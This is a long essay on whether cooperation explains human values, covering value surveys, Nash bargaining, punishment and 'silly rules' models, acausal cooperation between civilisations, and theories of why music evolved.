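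An idea is no less moral for being rare, although its rarity is evidence that it isn't universal. Few people give a kidney to a stranger, and many would consider it one of the best things a donor ever did. An ethnographer describing what most people in a village believe could easily leave the donor out.

A better reply is that large societies need impartial rules. If every judge favoured her cousins, nobody could rely on a contract with a stranger, and even those cousins would lose cases before other judges. So people learn to admire impartiality, and some apply it well beyond the dealings that made it useful, as utilitarians did when they extended moral concern to animals.

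Capraro and Perc (2018), in *Grand challenges in social physics*, point to experiments in which people choose between ways of allocating money. Suppose someone must either give two strangers 10 pounds each or give one of them 25 pounds and the other 5. A person who wants the greatest total will choose the unequal split, and a person who cares most about whoever ends up with least will choose the equal one. Both are impartial, and neither has to expect anything in return. Cooperation may explain how they learned to set their own interests aside, but it gives neither a reason to prefer one allocation to the other.

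### What a complete theory of morality would leave out

Cooperation may yet explain some of the values that Curry's laboratory lists as gaps. Honesty looks the easiest to explain, since partners who lie to each other cannot coordinate for long. Liberty is harder. In their reply to Wong, Curry and colleagues describe autonomy as partly a freedom from being forced into other people's cooperative schemes. People can benefit from respecting one another's freedom, but a person may want to be left alone even when joining in would benefit them more.

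Wong's own objection goes beyond morality in the narrow sense. He thinks moral ideals also help people form a picture of a worthwhile life, which can include beauty. Confucians value rituals of greeting, dining and mourning because they express respect, but also admire the grace with which someone performs them. Curry and colleagues accept that a fulfilling life involves more than cooperation, and write that some of the many goals humans have are "not social at all".

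So even if their theory succeeded completely, it would leave many human values unexplained. For example, two families may show equal respect for their dead, but mourners may find one funeral beautiful and the other clumsy. Cooperation could explain why both families held a funeral and why the neighbours came, but not what made one funeral beautiful.

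## How much of what people value is about something other than cooperation?

Sorting philosophers' lists of things that people value for their own sake gives one estimate of how much of what people value lies outside cooperation. Surveys that ask people which principles guide their lives give a second estimate, and surveys that ask what makes their lives satisfying give a third.

### Two philosophers' lists

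The American philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. *Complexity of value* (2016), a LessWrong wiki page last edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reproduces his list of 18 entries. The legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980).

The table sorts both lists by content. An entry is partly cooperation if only some of what it covers is a way of cooperating.

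| | Frankena's 18 entries | Finnis's seven goods |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of cooperation | 2: fair distribution; peace and security | 0 |
| Partly cooperation | 4: virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; freedom; a good name | 2: sociability; practical reasonableness (thinking well about how to live) |
| Not cooperation | 12: being alive, conscious and active; health; pleasure; happiness; truth; knowledge; beautiful things; the experience of beauty; a balanced life; power and achievement; self-expression; adventure and novelty | 5: life; knowledge; play; the experience of beauty; religion (a concern with the ultimate order of things) |

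So about two thirds of Frankena's entries and five of Finnis's seven goods are about something other than cooperation. One could reasonably dispute parts of this sorting. For example, people who express themselves usually hope somebody will listen, and most religious people worship together. But moving self-expression and religion to the middle row would still leave 11 of Frankena's entries and four of Finnis's goods in the bottom row.

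The way Frankena grouped his entries matters more. He listed beautiful things and the experience of beauty separately, but put affection, love, friendship and cooperation in one entry. If we split that entry into four and merge the two about beauty, truth with knowledge, and pleasure with happiness, the list still has 18 entries, but the number that are not about cooperation falls from 12 to 9, even though we classify each value as before. The lists are therefore good evidence that people value many kinds of things besides cooperation, but the exact fraction means little.

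People might want some of these things only because they help them cooperate. *Complexity of value* suggests testing this kind of explanation by looking for a better way to achieve the supposed goal. More freedom may make people a little happier, but someone who cared only about happiness would do better to fill the world with brains set to maximum pleasure. If that prospect appals us, we probably don't want freedom only for the happiness it brings.

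The same check works for cooperation. Suppose a woman who studies beetles has made good friends at a beetle club. If she would miss the beetles after switching to an equally friendly choir, she values something about them as well as the friendships. The check concerns only what she wants now, so her interest may still have evolved because it made her ancestors useful to their neighbours.

### Ten values in 63 nations

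Surveys can show how much each value matters to people, which a list of values can't. Many surveys use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), which identifies ten basic values and traces them to three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. The last two are close to cooperation, but we can't use them to work out what share of values is too, because the same value can come from several requirements.

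Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rated the ten values. Participants rated single items, such as "social justice" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi adjusted the ratings so that each sample averaged about 4, because people in some countries give higher ratings to everything.

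| Value | What it aims at | General population, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought, creating, exploring | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety and social stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
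| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence ranks first in every column, as one would expect if cooperation were central to human values. But self-direction ranks second or tied for second, and it includes curiosity and creativity, which a person can enjoy alone.

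If we sort these values as we sorted the philosophers' lists, two are mainly about cooperation (benevolence and conformity), three are partly about it (universalism, security and tradition), and the other five have little to do with it. People in the general population rate the mainly cooperative values about 4.5 on average, the partly cooperative ones 3.9 and the other five 3.5.

The categories do not cleanly separate cooperation from other values. Universalism includes a world of beauty and unity with nature alongside equality and peace, while returning favours counts towards security. The survey also included true friendship, mature love and meaning in life, but Schwartz and Bardi left these items out of the ten scores because their meaning was not the same everywhere. The table may therefore understate how much people value particular friends and partners.

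People in most countries rank values in much the same order. In the general-population samples, the correlation between one nation's ratings and the average for the others ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans (1 would be a perfect match). But black African teachers and students rated conformity above everything else and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports a similar order in most groups. We can't infer much from this agreement about whether non-human cooperators would have these values, because the participants were all human and could have inherited the same tastes.

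Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the order by what societies need. Above all, members of families and other close groups must support one another. People must also work hard and come up with new ideas, which would give societies a reason to encourage self-direction. They must also be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will become frustrated and stop contributing.

This last point assumes that people already have desires. A firm may get more work out of its staff by giving them Friday afternoons off, and one employee may spend that time fishing. The firm's need for willing workers explains why he has the afternoon free, but not why he likes fishing.

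The wording of the survey probably favours cooperation too. A man who loves fishing and goes every week may still not consider it a guiding principle in his life, whereas honesty sounds like one. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence that people's ratings predict behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation, which suggests that the answers are sincere. But a sincere answer about principles can still leave out much of what a person enjoys.

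### What people find satisfying

*What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Silver, van Kessel and colleagues, 2021) reports a Pew Research Center survey that used a more open question. Interviewers asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies which aspects of their lives they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying. People answered in their own words, and coders sorted the answers into 20 topics.

| Answer | How it ranked | Share of people who mentioned it |
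|---|---|---|
| Family | First in 14 of the 17 economies | About half or more in Australia, New Zealand, Greece and the United States |
| Work | In the top three in most | From 6% in South Korea to 43% in Italy |
| Material well-being | In the top three in nine | 19% in South Korea, 42% in Spain |
| Health | In the top three in about a third | From 6% in Taiwan to 48% in Spain |

Friends were another common answer. About one person in five in the United Kingdom mentioned hobbies, and 15 percent of Americans mentioned religion, compared with no more than 5 percent anywhere else. The shares are hard to compare across countries because some people gave longer answers than others. At least half of South Koreans named a single topic, so material well-being could come first there with 19 percent, while in Spain it came second with 42 percent.

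None of the leading answers is a cooperative norm such as fairness or keeping promises. Family is one of Curry's seven cooperative values, but the people who mentioned it often talked about spending time with relatives or being proud of their achievements. A grandfather who is proud of his granddaughter's swimming is not giving or getting help. Answers about work were also mixed, since some people enjoyed their colleagues and others the intellectual challenge. People often wanted money for things that are themselves means to an end, such as paying off debts and buying food, although one answer mentioned riding motorcycles.

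So this survey makes cooperation look less important than Schwartz's does, but it may err in the opposite direction by understating it. People rarely mention what they take for granted. Someone whose neighbours have never stolen from her may not list their honesty as something that makes her life satisfying, but she would miss it if they started stealing. The survey also covered only advanced economies, where more people can take food and safety for granted and think about their hobbies.

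### Status, rivalry and revenge

People may be reluctant to admit some of what they want. Power comes last in all three of Schwartz and Bardi's columns, and neither Frankena nor Finnis listed revenge or the pleasure of beating a rival. Yet most of us have enjoyed seeing someone who wronged us fail. An account of what people value has to include such desires, whether or not they are worth having.

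Cooperation can explain a good deal of revenge, because the threat of revenge deters cheats. But deterrence works only if other people know about the revenge. Suppose a man secretly poisons the roses of a neighbour who once cheated him, and the neighbour blames the frost. The man has not deterred anyone, and he may still be satisfied. Cooperation may explain why he is vengeful, but he wants the neighbour to suffer even if that deters no one.

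Status also helps people cooperate. People known to be skilled and honest attract partners, and an accepted ranking can settle a dispute without a fight. Rivalry is harder to explain this way. If two brothers each earn £40,000 and each wants to earn more than the other, doubling both incomes satisfies neither. No deal can give both of them what they want, though they might agree to stop talking about money. Millidge suggests that this kind of envy may have evolved as a check on people who were becoming too powerful, but an extra thousand pounds would hardly make either brother a threat to the other.

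### What people want, and what others tell them to want

John Wentworth, an AI researcher, thinks that what people call goodness differs from what they value. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he proposes that we find out what we value by imagining things and noticing which we yearn for. His examples include a great night of dancing, play-fighting with friends, sitting alone on his balcony watching the city, and a mathematical theory of how minds work.

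Wentworth learned about goodness from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films. The lessons included not stealing, sharing with other children, obeying authority and not picking his nose. He thinks the rule against stealing spreads because it helps people trust one another, while other rules spread because they express some people's disgust, make children easier to manage or serve political ends. The resulting code need not match what anyone wants. When a society condemns homosexuality, for example, a gay man usually remains attracted to men but may also feel ashamed of it.

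If Wentworth is right, even a complete explanation of moral codes would leave most of his examples unexplained. But his division between goodness and values does not match the one between cooperation and everything else. Obeying a pointless rule may help nobody, and he says that love is a large part of both goodness and what people want.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes objects that people can really want what others have taught them to want. He imagines a twelve-year-old girl who thinks a crop top with giant sweatpants looks wonderful. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but her enthusiasm is real. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes, so she has not made that norm her own. She also has a favourite way of arranging her pillows that she learned from no one. Byrnes thinks Wentworth contrasts wants like the pillow arrangement with norms like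 the parents' advice, and overlooks wants like the clothes.

Wentworth largely accepts this. He replies that the style is one of her values if she yearns for the clothes themselves, but not if she mainly wants people to like her. His answer is sensible, but it means that a value can start as a social rule. For example, a child who learns to share because adults insist on it may grow up to love fairness for its own sake. So even when cooperation explains a value, we can't assume that the value belongs to goodness and not to what people really want.

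Another commenter argues that goodness exists largely to make people cooperate when they don't feel like it, and that anyone who ignores it while others obey is taking advantage of them. In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), Wentworth replies by comparing goodness to religion. He argues that most people don't want to hurt others much, and that a society can enforce laws against theft and murder without accepting everything in the Bible. He concedes that low-trust societies can have such laws and still be bad places to live, but thinks people can keep the useful parts of a moral code without the rest.

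Wentworth's test has trouble with duties that people accept but don't enjoy. One commenter counts helping sick friends among their values, yet feels no yearning at the thought of buying a friend's groceries and leaving them on the doorstep, and mostly finds it annoying. Wentworth could say that the commenter yearns for the friend's recovery, and sometimes that will be true. But a person may also do the shopping because they think friends ought to, and if only yearning counts, the test will exclude much of what people willingly do for one another.

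## Does a theory of cooperation say what to value?

People can make a deal without sharing or even understanding each other's aims. A shopkeeper who hates jazz can sell a trumpet to someone who loves it. So a theory of cooperation might explain how people with different aims cooperate without determining what those aims should be. The mathematics of bargaining is a good place to check this, because it shows exactly which facts about the parties the theory uses.

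### Dividing an inheritance

Nora and Tom inherit £10,000 and have to agree on how to share it. Each thousand pounds is worth one point of utility (a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome) to whoever gets it, so their utilities sum to 10 for any split they agree on. If they can't agree, they will go to court, and legal fees will leave each with £2,000, so their fallback payoffs are (2, 2).

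In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that only one rule for choosing an agreement meets a short list of conditions, such as that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get the same. The rule is to make the product of their gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. If Nora gets *x*, Tom gets 10 − *x*, and the product is

(*x* − 2)(8 − *x*).

This is largest when *x* is 5, so the solution is (5, 5). If Nora had a better lawyer, she might leave court with £4,000 and Tom still with £2,000. The product would then be (*x* − 4)(8 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 6, so the solution would be (6, 4). Nora would get £1,000 more because of her greater bargaining power, although nobody goes to court.

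We didn't need to know what Nora or Tom would do with the money to get this far. Perhaps Nora will spend all of hers on paperclips and Tom all of his on staples, and neither wants anything except to own more of them. Or perhaps Nora will spend hers on music and Tom his on a garden. The answer is (6, 4) in both cases, because the same numbers go into the calculation.

Those numbers do not measure whether Nora loves music more than Tom loves gardening. If we count each thousand pounds as two points for her instead of one, her fallback doubles to 8 points and her share to 12, which is still £6,000. Nash's solution depends only on how each person compares the possible outcomes, so it requires no comparison between one person's enjoyment and the other's.

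What the parties want does matter earlier, when someone lists the possible outcomes. If Nora likes hearing music outdoors, she and Tom could spend the whole £10,000 on a garden with a bandstand, which might be worth 8 points to each of them. If Tom likes gardens for their silence, that option is no longer available. But these facts about Nora and Tom have to come from outside the theory. Given them, Nora can use the theory to work out how much music she can expect to get, but not to decide whether to like music.

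### Many stable arrangements

Nash's conditions lead to one answer, but repeated dealings usually allow a great many. According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be stable if the players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again. The pattern must be achievable and must give each player more than they could secure with everyone else working against them.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's points, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. The theorem therefore covers some very unequal arrangements. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other alternates between defecting and cooperating, with both defecting forever if either departs from this pattern. The first player averages 1.5 points a round (0, 3, 0, 3 and so on), and the other averages 4.

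If the chance of another round is 0.9, the compliant player in a bad round can expect a total of about 14.2 points by going along with the pattern and 10 by rebelling. In a good round, she can expect 15.8 by going along and 14 by rebelling. So she has reason to accept the pattern, although steady cooperation by both players would earn her 30.

People who need to cooperate could end up in an equal partnership or in something closer to feudalism. To explain which one a society has, we would have to know where it started, who was powerful and what people happened to expect of one another. The theorem also takes the payoffs as given, as Nash's rule does, so it allows for different arrangements without explaining what people want from them.

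### Punishment can hold up a useless rule

In a large group, refusing to cooperate with a cheat also hurts everyone who did their share, but punishment can single out the cheat. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) found that cooperation can be stable if people punish both those who don't cooperate and those who fail to punish. More surprisingly, they found that the same arrangement can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group.

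For example, an invented village of 20 people has a rule that everyone must wear a thick woollen hat all summer, and each wearer loses 1 point in discomfort. If someone goes bareheaded, each of the other 19 fines them 0.5 points and loses 0.1 points by doing so. Anyone who fails to impose the fine is fined in the same way. A villager would save 1 point by going bareheaded, or 0.1 by letting a neighbour off, but would lose 9.5 points in fines either way. So everyone wears a hat and is ready to fine anyone who doesn't, although all 20 would be more comfortable without the rule.

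The same fines can enforce a rule about hats or a rule requiring a day's work on the village flood wall. The wall keeps the village dry, while the hats leave everyone worse off, so only the work on the wall counts as cooperation. The fact that people obey a rule, resent offenders and teach it to their children is therefore poor evidence that the rule helps them.

This may be harder to arrange in real villages. As with the neighbours who guard their fields at night, each villager may leave the punishing to someone else, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) also point out. Punishing those who don't punish would solve this, but it is harder to remember who failed to object than to see that a neighbour has no hat on. Offenders may also hit back. Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, allows for this and finds that punishment can still increase cooperation,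 but can't keep everybody cooperating if new types of behaviour keep appearing by mutation.

These difficulties limit how far punishment can enforce any rule, whether about flood walls or hats, so they give people no reason to choose one over the other. Competition between villages might favor flood walls, since a village that keeps its fields dry may outlast one that only makes people wear hats. But competition would work mainly against burdensome rules. A village is unlikely to perish because of a rule about which hand to eat with, since following it takes almost no effort.

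### Silly rules

Many rules have no obvious use, and some researchers think they help cooperation indirectly. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "important" if one person's obedience directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the arrows warm afterwards. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

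The word "silly" refers only to the direct effects of such rules. The Awá use bright feathers in headbands and bracelets for religious rituals and associate the feathers with spirits and ancestors, so a bright arrow is a serious matter to them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents deciding whether to stay in their group. In each encounter, an outsider could break a rule, with one agent as the potential victim and another looking on. The outsider obeyed only if the onlooker was a punisher, an agent willing to punish violations. Under an important rule, the potential victim gained 1 point if the outsider obeyed and lost 1 if he didn't. Under a silly rule, the victim's score didn't change either way. Punishers lost a small amount from their score each time they signaled their willingness to punish. An agent who left the group scored 0, so staying was better on average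 only if more than half of the members were punishers, and agents had to judge this from what they saw.

Silly rules gave the agents more evidence about who punishes. In one experiment, 60 percent of the members were punishers and the agents' estimate was correct, but it had only the weight of two observations, split into 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. After meeting a single non-punisher, an agent would lower its estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 percent, and staying in the group would look like a mistake. An agent whose estimate rested on 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers would lower it only to 30/51, about 59 percent. If nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, agents can learn who punishes from many encounters in which signalling slightly lowers their payoff but they have nothing else to lose.

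When that burden was low enough, about 75 percent of the groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40 percent of members were punishers, which made leaving the better choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When agents already had a confident and correct estimate of the share of punishers, silly rules gave them no useful information, and made groups more likely to shrink or collapse if signalling was burdensome.

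Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that silly rules can also give agents practice. Their agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error to collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one was responsible.

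Agents could also fire a beam at one another. The agent that fired lost 20 points and the agent it hit lost 35. In groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, an agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Other groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry. A third set of groups had no taboos.

Only the agents with taboos learned to avoid the poisonous berries, and for a while the groups with an additional, pointless taboo earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, and this advantage was clear in the fourth and fifth and weaker in the sixth. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so the pointless taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Once agents punished reliably, others learned sooner which berries to avoid.

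Cooperation might explain in this way why societies have arbitrary rules at all, but it does not explain why a society has one arbitrary rule and not another. The experimenters chose which harmless berry to forbid, and forbidding a harmless berry of any other colour would have given the agents the same practice. The experimenters also built in the reward for punishing, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such rules by themselves.

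Köster and colleagues repeat some examples of norms from Boyd and Richerson: wearing a tie, being kind to animals, and eating the brains of dead relatives. Most readers will feel that kindness to animals doesn't belong with the other two, and they may well be right. But punishment can't explain the difference, because it would work equally well to enforce all three.

### Social rules and personal ideals

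Several philosophers have distinguished the rules people need to live together from the things they live for. In "Social Morality and Individual Ideal" (1961), P. F. Strawson observed that people form conflicting pictures of an ideal life. One person admires ascetic retreat and another admires power or luxury, and the same person may feel drawn to each at different times. But a society can exist only if its members can rely on one another to follow some common rules. Strawson was sympathetic to a minimal view of morality, on which such rules are a kind of public convenience that matters because people need it for everything else they value.

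Strawson's ideals include human solidarity and working together, so cooperation can be an ideal as well as a social requirement. A monk and a trade unionist both need their neighbours to leave their belongings alone, but perhaps only the unionist thinks solidarity makes life worth living. Explaining why both respect property does not explain why the unionist values solidarity or why the monk prefers silence.

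In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining. He argued that moral constraints are the ones rational people would accept for their mutual advantage. He required that their preferences hold up under experience and reflection, but otherwise took them as given. His bargaining rule, unlike Nash's, compares the fraction of the possible gain that each party gives up. With fallbacks of (4, 2), Nora could get at most 8 and Tom at most 6, so each could gain up to 4 points. If each gives up half of that, they end at (6, 4), the same division as before. The two rules can disagree in more complicated cases, but both apply only if Nora and Tom already want something.

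T. M. Scanlon's theory is less like a market because bargaining power does not decide the result. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and a weak person's objection can count for as much as a powerful person's. Scanlon presented this as an account of only one part of morality, our duties to one another. He accepted that people also use "moral" more widely, for example when they criticise somebody for wasting a talent, even though this may wrong nobody.

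His test also depends on what is good or bad for people, so we have to know what they need and care about before we can work out which principles they could reasonably reject. For example, they can reasonably reject a principle that lets a neighbour use a drill all night, because they need to sleep. A creature that never slept would not have this objection.

These philosophers mostly studied what can justify a rule, and that doesn't settle where people's tastes came from. But their work shows that someone can develop a detailed theory of cooperation and still need to ask people what they want.

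### Cooperating with beings we know nothing about

If cooperation determined what to value, this should be obvious in proposals for cooperating with completely unfamiliar minds. Such proposals can't be based on shared biology or culture, so their recommendations must come from cooperation or from guesses about the other side.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, and defecting gives oneself $5. Each person gets $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates. Someone who knows that the others think as she does might reason that if she cooperates, they probably will too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.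 Many decision theorists reject it because her choice doesn't cause the others' choices.

Oesterheld applies the idea to civilisations too far apart ever to communicate. If the universe is large enough, some of them probably reason much as we do, so our serving their values would be evidence that they serve ours. He argues that all the cooperators should then try to maximise the same weighted sum,

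*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* measures how well things go by one party's values and each *w* is the weight that party receives.

No one can use this formula without first filling in the *u*'s. Oesterheld looks for them in evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution, which may offer clues to what evolved beings tend to care about. In one of his examples, an agent wants only to reduce suffering but lives where little suffering remains. Another agent, far away, wants art and interesting lives, and lives where there is plenty of both but also a great deal of misery. Each could do much more for the other's values than for its own. Both can gain by doing so, but only if each can work out, at least roughly, what the other cares about.

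Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, expects general norms to matter more than trades of this kind. Civilisations that cannot contact one another might all come to regard the same things as normal by reasoning about what others would accept, which he calls "acausal normalcy". His main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. He thinks a rule against entering someone's home without consent is a much better candidate than a rule about following the season's fashions.

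That seems right, because almost anything that has an inside can use the first rule, the one about homes, while the second matters only to creatures who wear clothes. But the rule about homes appeals widely because it leaves open what people do in them. Tom's neighbours can respect his fence whether he grows roses or stores staples behind it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that there may be a "cosmic host", meaning one or more very powerful beings or civilisations whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. If so, he thinks humans and the AI systems they build may have moral or practical reasons to respect its norms. He says much more about the need for humility than about what the norms might be. A commentator on LessWrong has proposed a minimal set of norms that very different beings might accept. These are to keep one's beliefs accurate, give some moral weight to everyone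 who can be harmed, make preventing extreme suffering a priority, cooperate with one's peers, and avoid irreversible mistakes.

Even this deliberately minimal list includes some values that come from its author rather than from cooperation. Partners need reasonably accurate beliefs, and caution is useful to almost anyone. But cooperators would prioritise preventing extreme suffering only if enough of them already cared about it, or if those who suffered had something to bargain with. Two civilisations of paperclip makers, for example, could keep every promise to each other without ever thinking about suffering.

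The same commentator then asks whether a universe in which everyone kept these norms would be worth living in. The commentator uses the term "Fun Remainder" for whatever beings with rich experience care about beyond the norms, which would include friendship, challenge, discovery and the pleasures of the senses, and considers two opposite views of it. One is that these things are biological baggage. Evolution gave play and curiosity to fragile, short-lived animals that had a lot to learn, and minds that can copy themselves and share knowledge directly may not need them. The other view, which draws on the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, is that any mind that sets its own goals needs something like an aesthetic capacity. This is the ability to pursue an aim without being able to say in advance exactly what would count as success, as a painter often does.

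If Wolfendale is right, some of the values that cooperation doesn't explain may be much less parochial than they look. But he concedes that a mind could have this capacity without any interest in art, beauty, empathy or love. It might spend centuries refining a pursuit that we could not recognise as one. So the argument makes it more likely that other minds would have open-ended aims of their own, but leaves it uncertain whether they would share any of ours. The argument is also about what independent minds need, and a mind with no partners might need this capacity just as much.

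The baggage view has a different weakness. It explains what play was for, but as with the taste for sweetness, the original function doesn't settle whether people now want play for its own sake, or whether they should.

### What cooperation filters out

Cooperation favours some values over others. When their fallbacks are (2, 2), Nora and Tom together save 6 points by agreeing, because the court case would have wasted them. But if Tom wanted only for Nora to have less money, every pound she gained would be a loss to him, and no division could please them both. People with directly opposed goals have nothing to offer each other, unless fighting would take away something that both want to keep. So where agents prosper by making deals, spite is a handicap, as is any goal that requires everyone else to fail.

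Oesterheld's conditions for partners in his scheme work as a filter of this kind. A partner must care about the state of the world, not only about its own thoughts and actions, and its concern must extend to the places where the other cooperators live. Those cooperators must be able to work out what it wants and act on it, and the exchange must leave everyone better off.

He illustrates the filter with an imaginary species, the Namuhs, who live in a part of the multiverse that we could never reach. They have art, humour, science and a sophisticated philosophy of decision-making, but they care only about things that involve other Namuhs. Since no Namuh could exist where we are, we could never do anything for them. The filter excludes them because their concern is too narrow, though their tastes may be very close to ours. If they took an interest in the art and humour of other species, they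 could pass the filter without changing what they find beautiful or funny.

Cooperation also favours things that are useful for almost any purpose. Nora needs money and free time for her music, Tom needs them for his garden, and both need to know whose promises they can trust. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called goods that people want whatever else they want "primary goods", and included liberties, opportunities, income and wealth among them. Very different cooperators could well agree that some of these are important. But they would be agreeing on instrumental values, and solitary creatures would want safety and knowledge too.

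A means can also become an end, as when a child who was made to share grows up to love fairness. But if a brother and sister both learn arithmetic to help in their parents' shop, only one of them may come to love mathematics. Helping in the shop explains why both had the chance to develop that love, but not why only one did.

The filter may most favor pleasures that people can share. If ten people want to hear the same band, one concert can satisfy them all, but if all ten want to be the town's best trumpeter, nine will be disappointed. A society has reason to encourage the first wish over the second, so cooperation helps explain why communities support music. Communities would have the same reason to support fireworks, football and public executions, which have all drawn large, enthusiastic crowds.

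How much a filter explains depends on how many alternatives get through it. If a block of flats forbids noise after ten o'clock, the drummers will leave. The tenants who stay may read, knit, play chess or watch films with headphones on. If there were only one quiet way to spend an evening, the rule would determine how they spent it, but there are hundreds, and the rule doesn't explain why a tenant picks one over another.

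Many different values also seem compatible with cooperation. Italy and Japan both enforce contracts and punish theft, yet their traditional music and gardens are very different. Their people have the same kind of ears and eyes, so we would expect beings with other senses to differ more. A machine that wanted only paperclips might have less to trade than someone with many interests, as Millidge says, but it could keep its contracts just as faithfully. And if Nora only needs Tom to keep their agreement, it makes no difference to her whether he spends his share on a garden or on boxes of staples.

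## Did music and the sense of beauty evolve for cooperation?

A taste for art might have evolved because it helped our ancestors work together, even though Nora and Tom can keep an agreement whatever music they like. Music is the best case for this idea because people so often make it together. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for music. In two of them, music helped people cooperate, either by bringing them closer together or by giving others reliable evidence of their commitment. The other two are that music is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, or that it evolved to attract mates.

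### Singing instead of grooming

Monkeys and apes maintain friendships partly by grooming each other's fur in pairs. If each animal groomed every companion for ten minutes a day, it would take a little over three hours in a group of 20 and sixteen and a half hours in a group of 100. But a song takes no longer with a hundred singers than with five. Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) argue in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* that music let our ancestors form friendly ties in larger groups than grooming alone could support.

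They think the process could have started without natural selection. People may have invented simple kinds of music, much as they later invented dairy farming. Once some populations kept cattle, selection favoured adults who could digest milk. Similarly, once people sang and danced together, those who were keener on it or better at it may have made more allies and left more descendants.

This would explain some widespread features of music. A steady beat lets dancers predict when the next step is due, a small set of fixed pitches helps singers match one another, and repetition makes a song easy to learn. Savage and colleagues argue that these features help groups much more than soloists.

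They also cite experiments in which young children shared more fairly after a musical game than after a similar game without music, and adults in singing classes felt close to their classmates sooner than adults in other classes did. Dancing in time with others raises people's tolerance of pain, which researchers take as a sign that the brain is releasing endorphins, its own painkillers. A drug that blocks these chemicals removes the effect. *The origins and function of musical performance* (Dunbar, 2023) argues that bonding through endorphins is the primary function of music, and that uses such as courtship came later.

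The experiments are good evidence that making music together brings people closer, although it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the music rather than from coordinated activity in general. They are weaker evidence that music evolved for this purpose. Stroking a pet calms people down, but that doesn't mean people evolved to stroke pets. The comparison with grooming is also weak. Primates in larger groups spend more time grooming, but the link largely disappears once researchers account for other differences between species, such as whether they live on the ground.

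### Singing as evidence of commitment

Those last two criticisms come from Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*. They also doubt that groups needed anything extra to hold them together. Friends walking through a dangerous neighbourhood at night stay close because it is safer, without needing music to bond them.

Mehr and colleagues think music evolved as a credible signal, meaning one that is hard to fake. A group that drums and dances closely in time shows onlookers how many members it has and how well they work together. Potential allies learn that the group is worth joining, and rivals learn that it would be dangerous to attack. Singing to a baby is evidence that the parent is paying attention to it, which matters because the baby may want more attention than a parent with other children can give.

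Both uses fit a broad notion of cooperation. Alliances are cooperative, and Curry counts displays of strength among the solutions to problems of cooperation because a rival who backs down spares both sides a fight. He also includes caring for children. Mehr and colleagues accept that music played an important part in cooperative life, but they disagree with Savage and colleagues about whether a war dance makes the dancers loyal or shows other people that the dancers are already loyal.

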